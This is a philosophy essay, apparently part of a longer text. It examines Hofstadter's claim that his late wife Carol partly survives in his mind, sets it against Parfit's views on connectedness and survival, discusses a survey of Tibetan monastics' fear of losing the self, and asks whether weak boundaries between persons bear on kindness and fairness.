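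The woman on the train could apply these tests to her own upbringing. Her grandmother taught her to keep promises mainly by making her ashamed when she broke one, and meant the lesson to stick whatever her granddaughter later thought of it. By the tests of method and intention, that looks rather like indoctrination. But she can now ask whether a promise to be somewhere at half past seven still binds her when the train isn't moving. She can also ring her friend, explain the delay and offer to meet another day. If it doesn't occur to her to ring, her friend can fairly blame her rather than her grandmother.

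## Does anyone live on in other people's minds?

Suppose the grandmother who taught the woman on the train to keep her promises has since died. The woman still knows what her grandmother would say about being late, and sometimes hears her say it. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2007) argues that a little of a dead person's self can go on existing in the people who knew them best, so what most people would call a vivid memory can be more than that.

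### What Hofstadter thinks survived of Carol

Hofstadter's wife Carol died suddenly of a brain tumour in December 1993. She was 42, and their children were five and two. Looking at a photograph of her one day, he found himself saying "That's me!" In 1994 he wrote a long series of emails to his friend Dennett about what had become of her. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A brain represents the things it knows about by patterns of activity, which he calls symbols.
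2. It represents people in this way too, and the ones it knows well in great detail.
3. A self is also a symbol, the very complicated one that a brain builds up of itself. Because this pattern represents itself, he calls it a "strange loop".
4. A pattern can exist in more than one place, as a novel can exist in two languages.
5. So a detailed enough symbol for Carol in her husband's brain doesn't merely stand for her. To some extent, it *is* her.

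How much of a person lives on in someone else's mind depends on how detailed the copy is. Hofstadter compares his idea of Carol to a mosaic portrait made with much larger stones than her own idea of herself. He had coarse versions of many of her memories, including those of her childhood collie, Barney, and of summers in a cabin on a Michigan lake. He also divides a self into an outer layer of things everyone knows, such as rain and ice cream, a middle layer of things like the street you grew up on, and a core of your worst fears and deepest loves. He thinks someone as close to Carol as he was can take in much of the outer layer, some of the middle and only a little of the core.

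He therefore claims much less than immortality. What remains of Carol is "only a tiny fraction" of her, and it will fade over a couple of generations as the people who knew her die. He also accepts that each brain has one main self, which gets information from that body's senses and controls its movements.

Hofstadter worried that readers would attribute his idea to grief, and was relieved to find notes from before his wife's death in which he had already described it. The notes show that the idea didn't come from grief, but not that it is true.

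### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best reason to think that survival can be partial. Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy remembers his life and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. In a second version, the machine leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live and can talk to his copy on a screen. They are clearly two people, but the copy loves Parfit's wife and will finish his book, and Parfit argues that having such a copy is about as good as surviving.

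His main argument uses the operation in which surgeons put each half of your brain into a different head. Olson took this case to show that memory and personality aren't always enough to make someone you. Parfit drew a further conclusion:

1. If surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other, and the patient woke up with your memories and character, you would have what you want from survival.
2. If they moved both halves, you would be related to each patient in just the way you were related to the single patient.
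3. You can't be both patients, because they are two people, and nothing makes you one rather than the other.
4. But two successes don't add up to a failure, so you still have what you wanted.
5. Being the same person as someone in the future is therefore not what matters in survival.

Parfit thinks two other relations matter. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and he calls it strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

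Suppose a woman loses a tenth of her remaining links to her past self every year. At forty, she has about 12 per cent of the links to herself at twenty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), far below half. But from each day to the next she keeps more than 99.9 per cent, so she is fully continuous with the twenty-year-old. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity.

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) also imagines two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. Someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice could merge with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, and the resulting person would have both tastes and both plans. But if one always voted Labour and the other Conservative, the result would be a floating voter. Parfit thought this was neither clearly survival nor clearly death, so what matters in survival can come in degrees.

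### Getting from Parfit to Hofstadter

Anyone who wants to use Parfit's argument to support Hofstadter's conclusion needs something like the following steps:

1. What matters in survival is connectedness, not identity.
2. Connectedness comes in degrees, so a little of it is a little of what matters.
3. Any cause of the links will do, so years of conversation can serve as well as a brain.
4. The links can lead to someone who also has a mind of their own, as they do when two people merge.
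5. There were links of this kind between Carol and the pattern in her husband's brain.
6. So a little of what matters in Carol's survival is still there.

Parfit's first discussion, in *Personal Identity*, rules out the third step. He used the idea of "q-memory", which is like memory except that the experience might have been somebody else's. A q-memory must depend on that experience in the same way as an ordinary memory does, so hearing your wife talk about her collie doesn't give you a q-memory of the dog. By 1984, however, Parfit had decided that any cause would do. He compared this to artificial eyes. If they let a blind woman see as well as she used to, it hardly matters that they contain a plastic lens.

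Even then, the later state presumably has to come from the earlier one. Parfit describes a climber who falls and loses consciousness. His companion shouted something just before the fall and afterwards tells him what it was. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. This isn't a real memory, because it came from what his companion told him, not from hearing the shout. Carol's stories meet this requirement better, because her summers at the lake led to her memories, which led to her stories, which led to her husband's picture of the lake.

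Hofstadter loses sight of this requirement when he says that Parfit's "psychological continuity" means what Hofstadter would call "psychological similarity". A stranger who happened to share all of Carol's tastes would be very similar to her, but nothing in the stranger's mind would come from Carol's.

The argument is weakest at the fifth step. Parfit's copy on Mars *has* Parfit's intentions, whereas Hofstadter mostly *knows* what Carol's were. A biographer can know Napoleon's plan to invade Russia without planning to invade it. One better case is Carol's strong wish that their two children be each other's best friends, which Hofstadter says influences him more now than when she was alive. But he had always wanted it too, so it is hard to say how much of the wish is hers. A clearer example would be something he does only because she wanted it.

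There is also no continuity between Carol and the pattern in her husband's brain. The woman of forty has few links left to herself at twenty, but she lost the others slowly, and each day led to the next. Between Carol on her last day and the pattern, nearly all the links are missing at once. At most there was a little connectedness, and Parfit doesn't describe anything like that as surviving. He says that after his death people may still remember him, have thoughts he influenced and act on his advice. He finds this consoling, but he lists these as relations that remain when no living person is him.

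### Could the copy feel anything?

An obvious objection is that a model of Carol doesn't have Carol's experiences. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* makes a related complaint about the whole theory, that some mathematical statements refer to themselves without being conscious.

In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) asked Hofstadter whether the Carol in his brain might be merely a simulation, of the kind we evolved to predict what other people will do. He replied that there is no sharp line between simulating a complex thing and being one, and that a detailed enough pattern is the soul itself. That may well be right about Parfit's copy on Mars, but it doesn't help much with Carol, because Hofstadter says his copy of her is nowhere near that detailed.

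If a rough model of a person were enough for a little experience, fictional characters might have some too. Hofstadter suggests that J. D. Salinger's idea of Holden Caulfield, the unhappy narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, was rich enough to have something like a soul in miniature. Few people would accept what follows from this, which is that Salinger's head contained a slightly miserable boy and that novelists should hesitate to hurt their characters.

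A better reply is that the experiences are real but belong to the husband. Hofstadter imagines his sister eating a falafel at their favourite place in San Jose and telling him about it on the phone an hour later. His mouth waters, and the enjoyment he feels is his own. Similarly, if he laughs at a joke because years with Carol taught him to find such jokes funny, her sense of humour still influences a living mind, but the amusement can be his alone.

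This is plausible, but it doesn't help with what hurt him most. He says Carol's loss troubled him more than his own, because she would never see her children grow up. At their daughter Monica's third birthday, he tried to look at Monica "for Carol". If he alone experienced seeing her, Carol still missed the birthday.

### How much of it is Carol's?

People influence each other all the time, but nobody thinks a maths teacher survives in everyone she taught long division. Hofstadter can reply that he knew Carol in far more detail than a pupil knows a teacher, and that there is no sharp line between influence and survival. But while Carol was alive, she could tell him when he had misjudged her. If he now misjudges what she would think of a new film, she can't correct him. People also tend to reshape their memories into forms that come naturally to them, so the Carol he remembers may slowly come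 to share his opinions and grow less like the real one, while seeming as vivid as ever.

One of Hofstadter's own stories suggests that people can live on in other minds. A friend described a trip so vividly that a few years later Hofstadter was convinced he had taken it himself, until the friend showed him the photographs. Hofstadter asks what the difference is between real memories and pseudo-memories like this one, and answers "Very little." That may be true of how they feel. But Hofstadter never went on the trip, and who survives depends on facts of that kind.

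A third objection is that much of what Carol passed on is too common to be *her*. Millions of people love Chopin. Hofstadter partly agrees. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that ideas alone can't carry a soul from one brain to another, and that living with someone for years does far more. In the book he says that a soul is made unique by its innermost side, such as a constant feeling of being inferior to other people. But he thinks this core hardly transfers at all, so the parts of Carol that are easy to copy mostly don't set her apart.

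Hofstadter's best answer would be to point to particular details. Plenty of people had a childhood dog, but anyone who knows about Barney probably learned about him from Carol or her family. But a good biography would single her out just as well. Hofstadter accepts this, saying that even the slips of paper on which he wrote down her witty remarks hold an "infinitesimal sliver" of her consciousness, and that his notebooks about her hold a somewhat larger but still tiny piece. It is more natural to conclude that details about a person, however many, don't add up to some of the person.

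Carol left a great deal in her husband's mind, and some of it still guides what he does. That is worth caring about, but "survival" is too strong a word for it.

### Monks who deny the self and fear losing it

Parfit wrote that his view of identity changed how he felt. It had seemed to him that he was moving through a glass tunnel towards darkness, and then the walls disappeared. He cared less about his own death and more about other people. He added that the view might affect others differently.

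Buddhist teaching, which denies a lasting self, makes a similar promise. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested it by surveying 520 people, including 60 Tibetan monastics from monasteries in two places in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They asked whether some core of the person stays the same throughout life, and how connected each person was to their future self in a week, a year and five years. Every monastic gave the lowest possible rating for their connection to their self five years ahead.

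A larger group, including 300 monastics, answered questions about death, some of which measured fear of losing the self. One was whether dying in a year was frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self". Finally, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined having six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They could take it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers varied how much longer the stranger would live, from a month or less to more than five years.

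| | Tibetan monastics | Lay Tibetans | Bhutanese | Hindus | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a core self (1–7) | 1.71 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 5.38 | 5.45 |
| Connection to future self (0–100) | 6.1 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
| Say that having no lasting self helps them cope with death | 95% | 45% | 75% | 67% | Christian 0%, non-religious 9% |
| Fear of losing the self (1–7) | 5.74 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 3.27 | Christian 3.11, non-religious 3.33 |
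| Always keep the medicine | 72.1% | Not tested | Not tested | 34.3% | Christian 25.7%, non-religious 31.2% |

The monastics denied the self most firmly, feared losing it most, and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Overall, they feared death no more than most of the other groups did. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist *should* answer, put the ideal fear of losing the self at 2.23.

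Nichols and colleagues doubt that this was a fluke, because the two surprising results fit each other. They suspect that the monastics, like anyone else, still feel that they are the people who had their past experiences. They cite the autobiography of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan teacher, which describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones. If the doctrine undermines the hope that the self continues after death but leaves the feeling of having one now, death may look worse to the monastics than to a Christian or a Hindu.

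This is a reasonable guess, but the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone as their beliefs changed. Monastics differ from the other groups in many ways, and some may have thought they could do more good with the six months than a stranger could. Two thirds of the Hindus said that having no lasting self helped them cope, though as a group they believed in a core self, so that answer is weak evidence of what someone believes. None of the monastics were long-term meditators, and their tradition holds that only prolonged meditation removes the instinctive sense of self.

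So the study doesn't show what would happen to someone who had really stopped believing in a self. But it does count against the idea that teaching people to deny the self is enough to make them calmer or kinder. Even Parfit expected always to have some doubts about his view, much as someone looking out of a window at the top of a skyscraper is afraid despite knowing there is no danger.

### Do weaker boundaries make a case for kindness?

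People who deny the self might have good reason to be kinder, whatever effect denying it actually has on them. We care about our own future in a special way because we think it will be *ours*. If a future is yours only through links that can be stronger or weaker, the difference between your future and mine is smaller than it seemed. But you could respond by caring less about your own future and no more about mine. For example, a 20-year-old smoker who feels little connection to himself at 60 may just keep smoking.

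Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, also doubts that people who find it natural to put their own future first need to give a special argument for doing so. He points out that Parfit gives no argument for treating pain as important in a way that the smell of eucalyptus isn't.

Hofstadter's view supports concern for others more directly, but only for some of them. He pictures people as smudges along a line, which overlap a great deal when they are half an inch apart and not at all when they are a hundred miles apart. If I should care about people because they are partly me, I have a reason to help my wife but none to help a stranger in another country. But the stranger's toothache is a reason to help because it hurts *him*, even if we have nothing in common.

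Weak boundaries between people could also cause trouble for fairness. It is sensible to put up with the dentist today to avoid a worse toothache next year, because the same person suffers and benefits. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, treat a whole society as if it were one person. Suppose a tax makes a poor woman worse off by ten units of happiness and her rich neighbour better off by eleven. The total rises by one, but the poor woman gets nothing for her loss. If the boundary between the two women is weak, it is less clear what is wrong with the tax.

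Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, accepted something like this. He thought the boundaries between people mattered less than we suppose, and that weak links to one's past could also weaken what one deserves and how far old commitments bind. This wouldn't excuse the woman on the train, who made her promise last Tuesday. Even a man who borrowed money from a friend forty years ago can't avoid repaying it by saying he has changed, because the friend still doesn't have the money.

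The argument can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that fairness applies within lives as well as between them. If distant parts of one life are a little like different people, it may be unfair to ruin a woman's old age for the sake of her youth.

Fairness between people requires only that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another, and Parfit's own example doesn't change this. When the man on Earth pinches himself, Parfit says, the copy on Mars feels nothing. The two share every memory up to that morning, yet the copy's forty good years on Mars won't make the man's heart attack on Earth hurt any less. The poor woman and her neighbour have far less in common, so the neighbour's eleven units can't make up for her loss either.
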